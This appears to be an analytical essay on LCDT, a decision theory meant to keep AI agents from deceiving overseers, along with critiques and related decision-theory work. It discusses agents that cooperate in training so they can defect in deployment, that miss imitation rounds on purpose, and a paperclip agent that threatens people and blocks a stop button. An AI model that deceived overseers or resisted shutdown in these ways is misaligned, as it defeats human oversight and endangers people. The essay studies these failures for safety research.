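This is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals 25/16, or about 1.56. Always defecting gives 1. The proposal reports that most analyses give 1/3 for this case, but that figure appears to come from the classic driver puzzle, where the first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If p is the probability of exiting, the expected utility in that puzzle is 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which peaks at p = 1/3. In (N,M)-Deception as stated, p = 1/3 would earn only 11/9, or about 1.22.

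The correction doesn't affect the proposers' main point that a CDT agent sometimes cooperates in training so that it can defect later. They also say that the probability of defecting might approach 1 if deployment nodes greatly outnumber training nodes, but planning in advance gives the opposite result. With one training node and nine deployment nodes, the best value of p is about 0.25, because an agent with nine later opportunities can let most of them pass.

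LCDT deletes the arrows from the agent's training decisions to the overseer. If the agent is at a training node, its choice therefore makes no difference to the payoff it expects. If it is at the last deployment node, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 0. At an earlier deployment node, cooperating can at best let the agent earn the same 4 later. Defecting is never worse than cooperating and is sometimes better, so the agent defects. In reality it is at the first training node, where it earns 1 and the overseer sees that it defected.

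This argument assumes that the agent assigns some probability to being in deployment. If the agent infers its likely location from a forecast that it always defects, it will conclude that the overseer stops it at the first training node. It is then certain that it is in training and has no reason to prefer either act. The forecast can therefore affect the agent's choice in this problem, at least in the extreme case, although the proposers claim that it doesn't affect the choices in their examples.

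### Rejected variants

Shimi and Hubinger considered four other theories before settling on LCDT.

- LCDT[N] lets the agent's influence pass through N decision nodes before cutting it. LCDT[0] is LCDT itself, and as N grows the theory approaches CDT. Even LCDT[1] is deceptive in Iterated Imitation, because the agent can foresee the final human's response to its early misses. It also modifies itself in every problem that allows this except Imitation, and sometimes cooperates in (N,M)-Deception.

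- Symmetric CDT cuts the arrows between all decision nodes, so the agent assumes that nobody influences anyone. This makes it useless for imitating HCH, which consists of people consulting one another. LCDT leaves the arrows between other agents alone if its own act does not affect them.

- Nash LCDT makes the same cuts as LCDT but assumes that the agents downstream will do whatever is worst for it. In Approval-Direction with a human, and in Argmax HCH with self-modification, it expects them to act uniformly at random, which leaves it indifferent between its options.

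- Nash CDT makes the same pessimistic assumption without the cuts, so the agent expects others to watch what it does and then respond in the most damaging way. The proposers thought it had all the problems of Nash LCDT and possibly more, and they doubted that an agent this paranoid would get much done.

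## Where the cut model describes impossible situations

If the agent in the kite example forecasts a 10% chance that it will burn the kite, its cut model has the owner flying it with probability 0.72 whatever the agent does. Burning still destroys the kite, so the full model and the cut model make these predictions for each act:

| Act | Kite | Owner | Full model | Cut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
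| Greets | Survives | Flies it | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Greets | Survives | Does not fly it | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Burns | Burnt | Flies it | 0 | 0.72 |
| Burns | Burnt | Does not fly it | 1 | 0.28 |

The cut model's prediction is only slightly wrong for greeting but much stranger for burning, where it gives a probability of 0.72 to the owner flying a kite that no longer exists. In Collman's original version, the owner could move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. Collman asked whether the first two options would do nothing once the kite had burned, or whether the agent should conclude that its attempt to burn the kite had failed.

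The cut model's probabilities for the kite and the owner are each accurate on their own. If the agent acts as it forecasts, the kite survives with probability 0.9 and the owner flies it with probability 0.72 in both models. But the cut model treats these events as independent, so it assigns probability 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072 to the owner flying a burnt kite, while the full model assigns 0.

### Why the model still produces an answer

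When the agent considers burning the kite, it removes the rule for its own act and sets the act to "burn". LCDT also removes the rule for the owner's decision, but replaces it with fixed probabilities instead of a fixed value. It is as if someone spun a wheel that lands on "fly" 72% of the time and made the owner do whatever came up. The cut is therefore equivalent to a second, random intervention on the owner. Shimi and Hubinger's *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* uses this description for the rejected variant Symmetric CDT, which intervenes on every other agent's decision node by replacing it with a probability distribution.

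For the kite, the result is

Q(kite, owner | do(a)) = P(kite | do(a)) × Q(owner)

Each factor is an ordinary probability distribution, so the probabilities of the four combinations add up to 1 for either act. The same is true of larger graphs. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) note in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that a causal model without cycles has exactly one solution once we fix the background conditions. Deleting arrows cannot create a cycle, so the model still has a solution after LCDT makes its cuts.

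Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes this kind of graph as a plan for a simulator, which visits the nodes in order and uses each node's rule to set its value. In one example, a player adds the numbers on a green die and a red die. Holtman makes a counterfactual version by replacing the red die's rule with one that always gives 6, and the simulator runs as before. He is also the commenter who called LCDT's cut model a planning world and found it weird but not incoherent, because such models never crash.

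LCDT passes the computability test provided that every node has a rule for every combination of its causes, including combinations that have probability 0 in the full model. Halpern and Hitchcock's equations meet this condition by definition, because each one is a function of all possible values of the other variables. Conditional probabilities estimated from experience may not meet it. For example, nobody has observed how much noise a burnt kite makes in flight, so the probability of noise given that combination is 0 divided by 0. A learned function would still return a number, but passing the test does not make the answers sensible. Holtman warns that counterfactual models can push such functions far outside the conditions in which they were trained, and that the resulting outputs may be dangerous.

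### Why the second intervention is impossible

A combination can have probability 0 in the full model and still be possible. In Pearl's example of the execution, the first executioner never fires without a signal, but he would fire if something else moved his finger. Interventions are useful because they let us describe cases like this. But nothing could make the owner fly the kite after it has burned, so that combination fails the possibility test. An outside cause could give the owner another kite, but that would change a second variable that the intervention was supposed to leave alone.

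Variables are independently fixable if we can set each of them to any of its values while setting the others to any of theirs. This condition, closely associated with the philosopher James Woodward, matters most when variables are related by something other than cause and effect. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) considers properties that depend non-causally on other properties, as mental states may depend on physical ones. He argues that standard arguments against mental causation make mistaken assumptions about what we may hold fixed when we assess a causal claim.

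Halpern and Hitchcock similarly advise modellers not to use separate variables whose values are logically related. If one variable recorded whether a train was on the left track and another whether it was on the right, we could set both to "yes" and put the train in two places. *A Theory of Structural Determination* follows the philosophers Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis in requiring that causal claims of the form "if this had happened, that would have happened" relate distinct events. The kite's survival and the owner's flying it are not fully distinct, since the second includes the first.

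A graph can hide this kind of dependence. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers the hours a person spends in a day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers must add up to 24, so nobody can change one without changing at least one other. But if we draw the person's decision as a common cause of all four, the graph suggests that we can intervene on each separately. Setting each to 7 would then give a 28-hour day. The kite graph has the same fault. By convention, each variable has a fixed range of possible values, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains, so the graph still lists "flies the kite" as an option for the owner whatever has happened to the kite.

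Even where an intervention is possible, it may not be well defined. A standard example is total cholesterol, which combines components with different effects on the heart. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* concludes that total cholesterol is unsuitable as a cause in a study of those effects, because there is more than one way to change it. "Make the owner fly" is also ambiguous, because it could mean buying a new kite or moving the owner's arms. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) argues that real datasets seldom have well-defined interventions for every variable, and adopts a framework in which modellers must state the interventions they assume. In the kite example, they would have to specify the intervention on the owner before making LCDT's cut.

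An intervention need not be practical. We can calculate how the tides would respond to a weaker pull from the moon, although nobody can weaken it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* discusses this case and asks what entitles us to assume that we have written the equation the correct way round. The case doesn't show that impossible situations are harmless in a model, because a moon with less mass could exist, unlike a burnt kite in flight.

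Holtman avoids the impossibility by imagining that the owner of the burnt kite mimes flying it, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. If the decision node stands for the owner's gestures, every combination in the cut model is possible, and whether a kite is in the air becomes a separate variable that depends on both the gestures and the kite.

This solution works only if the person can still make the gestures. Collman later gave the example of an LCDT agent that deletes itself to free up disk space. In its cut model, its later self produces the same outputs as before, but a deleted program cannot even make the gestures. The same problem arises if one of the agent's acts would kill the owner. LCDT also has no rule requiring modellers to describe decisions as gestures or attempts. As its proposers define it, LCDT fails the possibility test whenever an act removes an option that the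 cut model still predicts someone will take.

### Two drawings of the same kite

Collman noticed that the kite's fate in the cut model depends on how we draw the graph before cutting it. Consider two drawings.

- Kite-first: the agent's act determines whether the kite survives, and the kite affects the owner's decision. Only the owner's decision has an agent tag.
- Options-first: the agent's act determines which actions are available to the owner. These options affect the owner's decision, and the kite exists exactly when flying it is one of them. The options node has an agent tag because it is part of the owner.

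Before the cut, both drawings give the same probability to every combination of act, kite and decision. In the options-first drawing, however, LCDT deletes the arrow from the act to the options. Flying is then available with probability 0.9 whatever the agent does, so the kite survives with probability 0.9 even after do(burn).

Suppose the agent wants to get rid of the kite, with a utility of 1 if it is gone and 0 otherwise.

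| Model | Kite survives after do(burn) | Utility of burning | Utility of greeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, either drawing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cut model, kite-first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cut model, options-first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent burns the kite under the kite-first drawing and is indifferent under the options-first drawing. If lighting a match were even slightly undesirable, it would leave the kite alone under the options-first drawing. CDT avoids this problem because it uses only the probability of each outcome given each act, so it makes the same choice under any two drawings that give the same probabilities. LCDT's choice also depends on which nodes lie between the act and the outcome, and on which of them have agent tags.

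A defender of LCDT could reject the options-first drawing as a bad causal graph. If the wind destroyed the kite, the owner would have fewer options, but this drawing has no arrow from the kite to the options and so predicts no change. Halpern and Hitchcock say that once we choose the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions. By that standard, only the kite-first drawing is correct, and the two drawings were never fully equivalent.

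This is a good answer to the example, but invariance also fails in cases where the defence does not apply. In the version of the story where an intact kite makes a noise when the owner flies it, the noise has a utility of −10 for the agent and burning the kite has a utility of −3. We can draw arrows to the noise from both the kite and the owner's decision, or from the owner's decision alone. The arrow from the kite seems redundant, because nobody can fly a kite that isn't intact. The two drawings therefore describe every possible situation in the same way, and no possible intervention could show that either was wrong.

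After the cut, the two drawings lead to different decisions. Greeting has an expected utility of −10 × 0.72 = −7.2 in both. With the arrow from the kite, burning guarantees silence and has a utility of −3, so the agent burns the kite. Without that arrow, the owner still makes noise with probability 0.72 after the kite is burnt, which gives burning an expected utility of −3 − 7.2 = −10.2, so the agent greets the owner. Invariance fails here because possibility fails, since the drawings differ only about what would follow from an impossible event, and the cut model gives that event a probability of 0.72.

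Collman gave another example, based on the agent that deletes itself. We can draw an arrow straight from the deletion to the available memory, or add an intermediate node for the amount of memory that the agent's future self occupies. The second drawing describes the same process in more detail. But if the intermediate node is tagged as an agent, an LCDT agent deletes the arrow into it and expects deletion to free no memory.

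Causal reasoning normally depends to some extent on the choice of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a traffic accident that an engineer attributes to the design of the road and a psychologist to the driver's recent break-up. They accept that such judgements are partly subjective, but they regard the effects of interventions as objective. Whether a kite burns when someone sets fire to it is an effect of an intervention, so it shouldn't depend on how the causal graph is drawn, but under LCDT it does. In a later paper, Woodward argues that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and proposes criteria for choosing them. An LCDT agent's decision theory would need to include similar criteria, which would have to determine which redundant arrows to draw.

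### Collman's dilemma

Collman argued that the problem extends far beyond kites because, in any plausible model of the real world, an action that has consequences will change what some other agent can later do. An agent that believes it influences no other agent must therefore believe that it influences nothing, or its model will be incoherent. For example, it might be 99% certain that the kite is gone and 80% certain that the owner is still flying it.

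He distinguished an agent's options from its choice among them. An LCDT agent can consistently assume that other people ignore its actions when they choose from a given set of options, since this only requires them to think strangely, but it can't consistently assume that they have options they don't have.

Shimi replied that the cut applies to options as well. The agent uses its forecast of its own action to average over the sets of options the owner might have, just as it does with the owner's choices. He suggested imagining that the human already has a model of what the agent will do, which nothing the agent does can change. He denied that the result was incoherent, since LCDT updates the other agent's distribution after cutting the link.

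We can draw Shimi's intuition as a graph in which an earlier forecast is "greet" with probability 0.9 and "burn" with probability 0.1. The agent normally follows the forecast, and the owner responds to the forecast instead of the kite. Observations of this world would match the full model, and nobody would ever see a burnt kite in flight. But if we intervene to make the agent burn the kite, the forecast doesn't change and the owner still flies the kite with probability 0.72. Another participant similarly compared LCDT to the smoking lesion, with the agent treating the owner's behaviour as a fact settled before its decision. This explains how the owner's *plans* could be independent of the agent's act, but not how the owner could carry them out without a kite.

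Hubinger accepted the incoherence and asked what harm it would do. Collman answered with the example of the agent that deletes itself, and added that LCDT agents would accept arbitrarily bad effects on other agents for a small gain elsewhere. Hubinger thought this tolerable because developers would see the behaviour in training and correct it. One could also object that an agent shouldn't make choices using a model it knows to be false, and this objection would remain even if every combination in the model were possible.

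To see whether the dilemma follows, consider three statements about the kite:

- Burning destroys the kite, and greeting leaves it intact.
- The owner cannot fly a burnt kite.
- The probability that the owner flies the kite is the same whatever the agent does.

The first two statements imply that the owner flies the kite with probability 0 after do(burn). By the third, the probability after do(greet) must also be 0. The three statements can therefore all be true, but only if the owner never flies the kite. So Collman's dilemma logically has a third option, in which the agent believes that it can destroy the kite, that it has no influence on anyone, and that the owner was never going to fly the kite.

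This option has a serious drawback. To use it in general, the agent would have to assume that people take only those actions that would remain available to them whatever the agent did. In Collman's version of the story, it would have to expect the owner to do nothing but gesticulate angrily, even if it nearly always greeted the owner and watched the kite go up. If one of the agent's possible acts would kill the owner, it could not expect the owner to do anything.

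Collman's premise that every consequential act changes someone's options is also too strong for many models. Suppose that instead of burning the kite, the agent can paint it blue. The owner flies a red kite with probability 0.8 and a blue one with probability 0.5. If the agent forecasts a 10% chance of painting it, the cut model gives flying a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77 for either colour. This probability is inaccurate, but the situations it describes are possible because the owner can fly a kite of any colour. The agent believes that it changes the kite but influences nobody, and its model still describes only possible situations.

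The dilemma arises more often when the model describes people's options more finely. After the agent has painted the kite, "fly the kite" is still available, but "fly the red kite" is not. Collman is probably right about a model that records every physical detail, since almost any change to the world makes some very specific action impossible. A model with broader categories would contain fewer impossible combinations but would also leave out some real effects on people.

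Shimi mainly replied that LCDT does not need to handle these cases. He argued that an agent can imitate HCH without changing anyone's options, and he was glad that LCDT would give it no incentive to change them. Collman answered that even an imitator's output will slightly change what some people can do later, whether or not the task requires it.

These replies are compatible, because an impossible combination affects the agent's choice only if the agent's utility depends on it, directly or through its effects. In the simple Imitation problem, utility depends only on the match with the human, so no amount of nonsense in the model about bystanders who later read the output would change the agent's choice. Impossible combinations can affect the choice of the agent that dislikes noise, because its utility depends on what happens to the kite and on what the owner does with it.

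### Collman's repair

Collman and Holtman each described a way of planning with an altered model that avoids the impossible combinations. (A different approach leaves the agent's beliefs accurate and changes its objective, using nested counterfactuals.)

Collman's repair generalizes the options-first drawing. We add a node for other agents' predicted options directly after the agent's decision, and route as many of the decision's effects through it as we can. LCDT treats this node as part of an agent and cuts the arrow from the decision to it. Everything we can deduce from those options then stays consistent with them.

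The node has to represent a prediction because an event cannot cause earlier ones. Suppose the owner cannot fly the kite until two months after the agent's decision. The options the owner will have then cannot cause the kite to survive now. But a present prediction of those options can come first in the graph, and the model can compute the intermediate events from it.

With the original forecast, the repaired model makes the same predictions for either act:

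| Kite | Owner | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Flies it | 0.72 |
| Survives | Does not fly it | 0.18 |
| Burnt | Does not fly it | 0.10 |

On the narrower reading of LCDT's rule for cutting, the model no longer assigns any probability to the impossible case of a burnt kite in flight. On the literal reading, LCDT also cuts the arrow from the owner's options to the owner's decision. The owner then flies the kite with probability 0.72 whether or not flying is an option, so the impossible case has probability 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072. Combining the owner's options and decision into one node would avoid this on either reading.

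In Collman's repaired model, the kite survives with probability 0.9 even after the agent burns it, which is impossible if "burn" means that the kite burns. The act has to mean something like holding a match to the kite. Collman's repair treats the agent's act as an attempt that may achieve nothing, as Holtman's interpretation does with the owner's act. Collman accepted this consequence and predicted that an agent using the repaired model would expect to fail if it tried to burn the kite.

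Collman still worried that the repair might be too limiting. Most actions that matter change somebody's options, so the agent would expect most of its actions to have no effect. For example, a new bridge gives people another way to cross a river, so an agent using the repaired model would expect its construction work to make no difference to whether the bridge existed. Without the repair, an LCDT agent could at least build the bridge, though it would ignore what people did with it. Collman was also unsure whether the repair would interfere with imitation. It would if the method routed the agent's output through the options node, because the agent would then see no connection between its choice and whether it matched. To avoid this, the arrow from the output to the match would have to stay direct. He did not think the repair would help with harmful side effects on other agents.

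### Holtman's counterfactual planning

Holtman's designs change a different part of the model. He represents an agent with two diagrams, a learning world and a planning world. The learning world shows the real situation, in which the agent acts, observes the results and uses them to improve its predictions of the environment. The planning world is a model that the agent builds from those predictions. At each step, the agent uses the planning world to choose an action, which it then takes in the real world. A factual planner makes its planning world as accurate as it can, while a counterfactual planner makes its planning world deliberately inaccurate in some respect.

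One of Holtman's agents has a stop button. In the learning world, pressing the button puts the agent into a "stop" mode, where it does nothing from then on. The agent also stops after a set number of steps, or if its expected utility rises above a limit, which Holtman uses as a sign that it has become too powerful. None of these mechanisms exists in the planning world. If someone presses the button there, the agent keeps working. It therefore has no direct reason to prevent anyone from pressing the real button.

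Suppose this agent gets a utility of 2 from burning the kite and 10 from a later task, which it will do unless the owner has stopped it. The owner presses the button with probability 0.9 if the agent burns the kite and 0.1 if it greets. A factual planner expects 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 from burning and 0.9 × 10 = 9 from greeting, so it greets. Holtman's agent expects to finish the task in either case, so it expects 12 from burning and 10 from greeting. It therefore burns the kite, and the owner will probably stop it.

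This planning world is wrong about the stop button but contains nothing impossible. Holtman separates the agent's compute core, the hardware and software that chooses its actions, from the physical world around it. In the examples, he changes only the software running in the planning world's core. A computer can send any available signal after receiving any input, so the agent's later actions can be fixed independently, unlike the owner's kite-flying. The agent still predicts that a burnt kite stays on the ground and that its owner will be angry.

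The method also does better than LCDT on invariance. The planning world depends on the environment only through the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action. Two diagrams of the kite and its owner will therefore lead to the same plan if they agree on those probabilities and on where the compute core ends, even if only one of them has a redundant arrow. An agent that can physically tamper with its own core needs further safeguards, which Holtman treats separately.

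Collman suggested that counterfactual planners use a false but coherent world model, while LCDT uses one that is incoherent by design. Holtman agreed, provided coherence is a matter of degree. He regards LCDT agents as one kind of counterfactual planner. He thinks a world in which a computer runs different software is more plausible than the worlds LCDT's cuts can produce.

However, Holtman's planning worlds keep the agent's influence on people, so counterfactual planning is not a direct substitute for LCDT. In Iterated Imitation, an agent with Holtman's stop button would still miss the early rounds on purpose, because it would expect the final human to respond to those misses.

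Holtman discusses a more serious case, in which an agent whose goal is to make paperclips might find that it could make more by threatening to kill people unless they helped. If its planning world represents people accurately, the agent will also predict that such threats work better when nobody can reach the stop button. In the planning world, the button does not stop the agent, but people's belief that they can use it affects how they respond. The agent would then have an indirect reason to block access to the button before making its threats. Holtman says it would lose this reason only if its overseers won every race to the button in its planning world.

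## The agent's forecast of its own action

An LCDT agent ignores its action's influence on other agents' decisions, so it needs a forecast of its own action to predict what those agents will do. Under the two conditions in the LCDT proposal, the forecast can matter only if the agent and another agent downstream of its action both influence the same later variable, and the first agent does so through a path that doesn't pass through other agents.

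Even then, the forecast may not change the agent's choice. Suppose the agent's utility is the sum of two parts, one that depends on its act and one that depends on the other agent's decision. A different forecast then raises or lowers the expected utility of every act by the same amount, so the best act stays the same. The forecast can change the choice only if the value of the agent's act depends on what the other agent does. For example, burning a noisy kite is worth the trouble only if the owner would otherwise fly it.

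### What the definition leaves open

In the discussion of *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi said he did not know where the forecast should come from. Holtman asked whether the forecast may use events before the decision. A robot that has rung nine of the last ten doorbells could forecast a 0.9 chance of ringing the next one, or it could ignore its record and forecast 0.5. Holtman thought this freedom might be useful because designers could tune the forecast to trade off suppressing manipulation against keeping the agent effective.

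Holtman gave the example of a football-playing agent that shoots better to the left, so the goalkeeper expects a shot to the left and moves that way. If the agent's forecast of its own action reflects its usual play, it will predict the goalkeeper's move and may do better by shooting right. Holtman considered this a form of deception and suggested a random forecast instead, which would remove the benefit of surprise. One of the proposers pointed out that the goalkeeper moves before seeing the shot, so there is no arrow from the shot to the goalkeeper's move for LCDT to cut, and LCDT needs no forecast. Holtman agreed that the example needed a series of shots, with a goalkeeper who learns from the earlier ones. The proposer also doubted that shooting right would be deceptive, since it shows exactly what the agent wants.

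### Forecasts and long plans

The forecast can determine whether an LCDT agent pursues a long-term plan. Shimi and Hubinger imagine an agent that wants paperclips and could now start a factory that its later self would have to keep running. The agent assumes that it cannot influence its later self, but if it already expects its later self to run a factory, it has a reason to make sure that one exists.

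Suppose building the factory costs 3 and running it is worth 10. The later self sends the command to run it with probability 0.9 if the factory exists and never sends it otherwise. If the agent forecasts that it will build with probability b, then in its cut model the later self sends the command with probability 0.9b whether or not the agent builds. Building then has an expected utility of 10 × 0.9b − 3 = 9b − 3, and not building has an expected utility of 0, so the agent builds if b is above 1/3.

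An agent that is certain it will build, or certain it will not, therefore does what it forecasts, so either forecast is calibrated. A CDT agent needs no forecast here, because it expects 9 − 3 = 6 from building and so builds.

One commenter suggested giving the agent a fixed forecast that it will do nothing after the present decision. Such an agent would not start the factory. But the commenter worried that it would not think anything through, because reasoning takes many steps and the agent would expect to stop after the first. If the agent instead expected to go on deciding much as it does now, it could make long plans again. Shimi called the worry about reasoning a fair concern for using LCDT to solve problems directly, though he thought an LCDT agent could still reason at length when simulating another system. The do-nothing forecast is also false for any agent that goes on acting, so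 calibration would rule it out.

### Two firms

Two firms sell the same product and have no costs. The first firm sets its output, q, and its rival sees q before setting its own output, r. The price is 12 − q − r. The rival maximises its profit, r(12 − q − r), by choosing r = (12 − q)/2.

A CDT firm takes this response into account. Its profit is q(12 − q)/2, which is highest at q = 6. The rival then produces 3, the price is 3, and the first firm earns 18.

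An LCDT firm cuts the arrow from its output to the rival's. If the firm forecasts that it will produce f, the rival in its cut model produces (12 − f)/2, whatever output q the firm chooses. The firm therefore expects a profit of q(6 + f/2 − q), which is highest at q = 3 + f/4.

The forecast matches the choice only if f = 3 + f/4, so f = 4. Each firm then produces 4, the price is 4, and the first firm earns 16. These outputs are also the equilibrium of the game in which both firms choose at the same time. If the first firm repeatedly replaces its forecast with its latest choice, each step reduces the forecast's distance from 4 to a quarter of what it was. Starting from a forecast of 12, the firm chooses 6, then 4.5, then 4.125.

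| Forecast | Output chosen | Profit expected | Profit earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 16.875 |
| 12 | 6 | 36 | 18 |

Only the calibrated forecast leads the firm to expect the profit it actually earns, but the firm would earn more with some other forecasts. If it wrongly forecasts that it will produce 12, it expects its rival to produce nothing. It then chooses 6, as CDT recommends, and earns 18. Holtman's random forecast, spread evenly from 0 to 12, has the same effect here as a forecast of 6, so the firm also earns slightly more with it than with the calibrated forecast.

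### What a calibrated forecast gets right

The calibrated firm rejects an output of 6 because it expects to earn only 12 from it. It would really earn 18:

| Output | Profit expected with a forecast of 4 | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 12 | 18 |

The firm is right about the output it chooses and wrong about the others. We can derive this pattern from LCDT's rule for a cut node, which averages the node's behaviour over the forecast. Suppose the agent correctly forecasts one definite act, a*. The forecast gives a* a probability of 1 and every other act 0, so only one term of the average remains:

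Q(d | u) = P(d | do(a*), u)

The right-hand side is the full model's prediction for an agent that takes a*. The cut model therefore assigns the correct probabilities to every other agent's decision when the agent takes a*. It makes the same predictions for every act the agent rejects, and these are wrong if another agent would respond differently to that act. The agent will not observe these errors as long as it does what it forecasts. For example, the LCDT firm correctly expects its rival to produce 4.

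The result applies to each agent's decision separately, so the cut model can still be wrong about combinations of events. Suppose the agent is certain to greet the kite's owner, but a gust of wind destroys the kite one time in ten. Both models then give probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the owner flying the kite. But the cut model treats the owner's decision as independent of whether the wind destroys the kite, so it gives probability 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072 to the owner flying a destroyed kite.

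The agent must also forecast a definite act. The earlier forecast of 0.9 is calibrated if the agent greets the owner nine times in ten, but it makes the cut model slightly wrong even after a greeting. If the agent is certain to greet and there is no wind, the cut model gives the correct 0.8 after a greeting. It also gives 0.8 after burning, when the owner has no kite to fly. The cut model now predicts an impossible situation only after an act that the agent rejects, though that prediction may be why the agent rejects the act.

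### When no definite forecast is calibrated

Suppose the agent and another person each choose heads or tails, and the agent earns 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. The other person sees the agent's choice and always chooses the opposite, so the agent never earns anything.

If an LCDT agent forecasts that it will choose heads with probability h, it expects the other person to choose tails with probability h. Its expected utility is then 1 − h for heads and h for tails. An agent that is certain it will choose one side therefore chooses the other, so its forecast cannot be calibrated.

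The noisy kite case has the same problem. The agent burns the kite if it forecasts a probability above 3/8 that it will greet the owner, and greets the owner if that probability is below 3/8, so an agent that is certain it will do one of these does the other.

A forecast that divides its probability between acts can still be calibrated. With h = 1/2, the agent is indifferent between heads and tails, and the forecast is correct if the agent tosses a fair coin. For the noisy kite, the agent would have to greet the owner with probability 3/8. If there are finitely many acts, at least one calibrated forecast always exists, by the kind of fixed-point argument John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria. But such a forecast is correct only if the agent breaks ties in exactly the right proportions, and LCDT has no rule requiring this. If the agent always chose heads when indifferent, the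 forecast of 1/2 would be wrong. Even if it tossed the coin, the agent would expect to earn 1/2 from a game it can never win, so it would pay to play.

This failure arises only for the forecast that the agent uses in choosing. An observer who knows that this forecast is 0.6 for heads can still be sure that the agent will choose tails. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the broader claim that observers cannot always predict a free agent, even if they have full information about it and it does not choose at random.

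### Ratifiability, deliberation and conjectures

A calibrated forecast of a definite act is closely related to what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called a ratifiable decision. An act is ratifiable if it still has the highest expected utility when the agent supposes that it has settled on that act. Under the cut model, the LCDT firm's only ratifiable output is 4. If it decided on 6, it would forecast 6 and then prefer 4.5. In the matching game, neither heads nor tails is ratifiable.

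Jeffrey had in mind cases such as Newcomb's Problem, where the agent's decision is evidence about a prediction that somebody has already made. The rival firm, however, has not yet chosen its output and will respond to what the first firm does. In the full model, 6 is the only ratifiable output, because the first firm would still prefer 6 after deciding on 4.

Decision theorists often illustrate instability with a story called Death in Damascus. A man can stay in Damascus or travel to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city it predicted he would choose. As the man becomes more inclined to stay, he becomes more confident that Death is in Damascus, which makes Aleppo more attractive. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, describes this as feedback between the agent's inclinations and the probabilities it gives to its own acts.

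Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process of this kind. The agent calculates the expected utility of its acts, shifts some probability towards the better ones, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing, which is called a deliberational equilibrium. In the cut model, gradual adjustment leads the firm to a forecast of 4 and the matching agent to 1/2. The factory agent ends up certain to build if its initial forecast is above 1/3, and certain not to build if below. LCDT as proposed keeps the forecast fixed while the agent chooses, so a designer who wanted a calibrated forecast would have to run such a process beforehand.

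Economists have also studied the LCDT firm's mistake. A conjectural variation is a firm's belief about how much its rival's output will change for each extra unit the firm produces. The rival produces half a unit less, so the CDT firm's conjecture of −1/2 is correct and the LCDT firm's conjecture of 0 is wrong. In 1981, Timothy Bresnahan proposed that conjectures should be consistent, meaning that they match rivals' actual responses around the equilibrium. The calibrated LCDT firm fails this test because it knows how much its rival will produce but not how that amount would change in response to its own output.

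The result is different when each firm holds a conjecture about the other, the case Bresnahan studied. With this demand and no costs, a firm that conjectures a response of v produces (12 − the other firm's output)/(2 + v). Its output changes by −1/(2 + v) for each extra unit the other firm produces. The conjecture equals this response only if v = −1, and competition then drives the price to zero. Consistent conjectures can therefore leave both firms with less profit than the false conjecture of 0, which gives each firm 16.

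### Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice

Some philosophers deny that an agent can usefully predict its own choice while deliberating. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends this view against Rabinowicz, who had divided it into two claims. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent gives none of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it gives them no probabilities at all. Any forecast an agent makes of its own action conflicts with the strong thesis, and a forecast that treats one act as certain also conflicts with the weak thesis.

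The conflict remains if the agent drops the forecast of its own action but keeps a prediction about the other agent. Rabinowicz notes that the strong thesis extends to every event whose probability depends on the agent's choice. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.72 to the owner flying the kite, and believes this probability is 0.8 after a greeting and 0 after burning. It can then calculate its probability of greeting as (0.72 − 0)/(0.8 − 0) = 0.9.

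One argument for the strong thesis, due to Spohn, assumes that an agent's probabilities determine the odds at which it will bet. Rabinowicz illustrates it with an agent that prefers act B to act A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. If a bet on A costs 10 and pays 15, the agent can gain 5 by taking the bet and doing A. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, the odds are the same but the gain is only 2, so the agent declines. Its willingness to bet depends on the size of the gain, so no odds could represent its probability of doing A. Rabinowicz accepts that agents have no betting odds for their current options. He concludes that probabilities need not match betting odds when the offer of a bet changes what the agent is likely to do.

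In Levi's own argument, an agent that prefers option *a* to option *b* should pay any price up to the full prize for a bet that it will choose *a*, because it can take the bet and then choose *a*. If its betting odds are its probabilities, it must be certain that it will choose *a*. By the weak thesis, *b* is then no longer an option, so a theory of rational choice has no option left to rule out.

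Rabinowicz objects that someone may be willing to do two things together but not one of them alone. A driver behind a slow vehicle may want to swerve and accelerate, but will not want to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Levi replies that an agent choosing the bet and the act together has no such doubt, and an agent considering the bet alone is not deliberating about the act.

Levi's position is milder than the title of his paper suggests. He allows that a deliberating agent can coherently assign probabilities to its options, but he thinks these probabilities are useless in deliberation and should not be used to calculate expected values. Spohn similarly argues that agents choose the act they like best, however probable it is. Rabinowicz answers that such probabilities do no harm and could save effort, since an agent might spend less time on an unattractive option it is unlikely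 to choose.

An LCDT agent may need the forecast to compare its options, but Levi rejects this use of it. For example, the LCDT firm is certain that it will produce 4, and it uses that certainty to calculate that producing 6 would earn only 12.

Levi and Spohn allow agents to predict their future choices. In his later work, Spohn also gives the agent probabilities for its present act, but calculates the best act from a reduced model that leaves those probabilities out. The strong thesis applies even to the factory agent's forecast of its later self, because whether the later self runs the factory depends on whether the agent builds it now.

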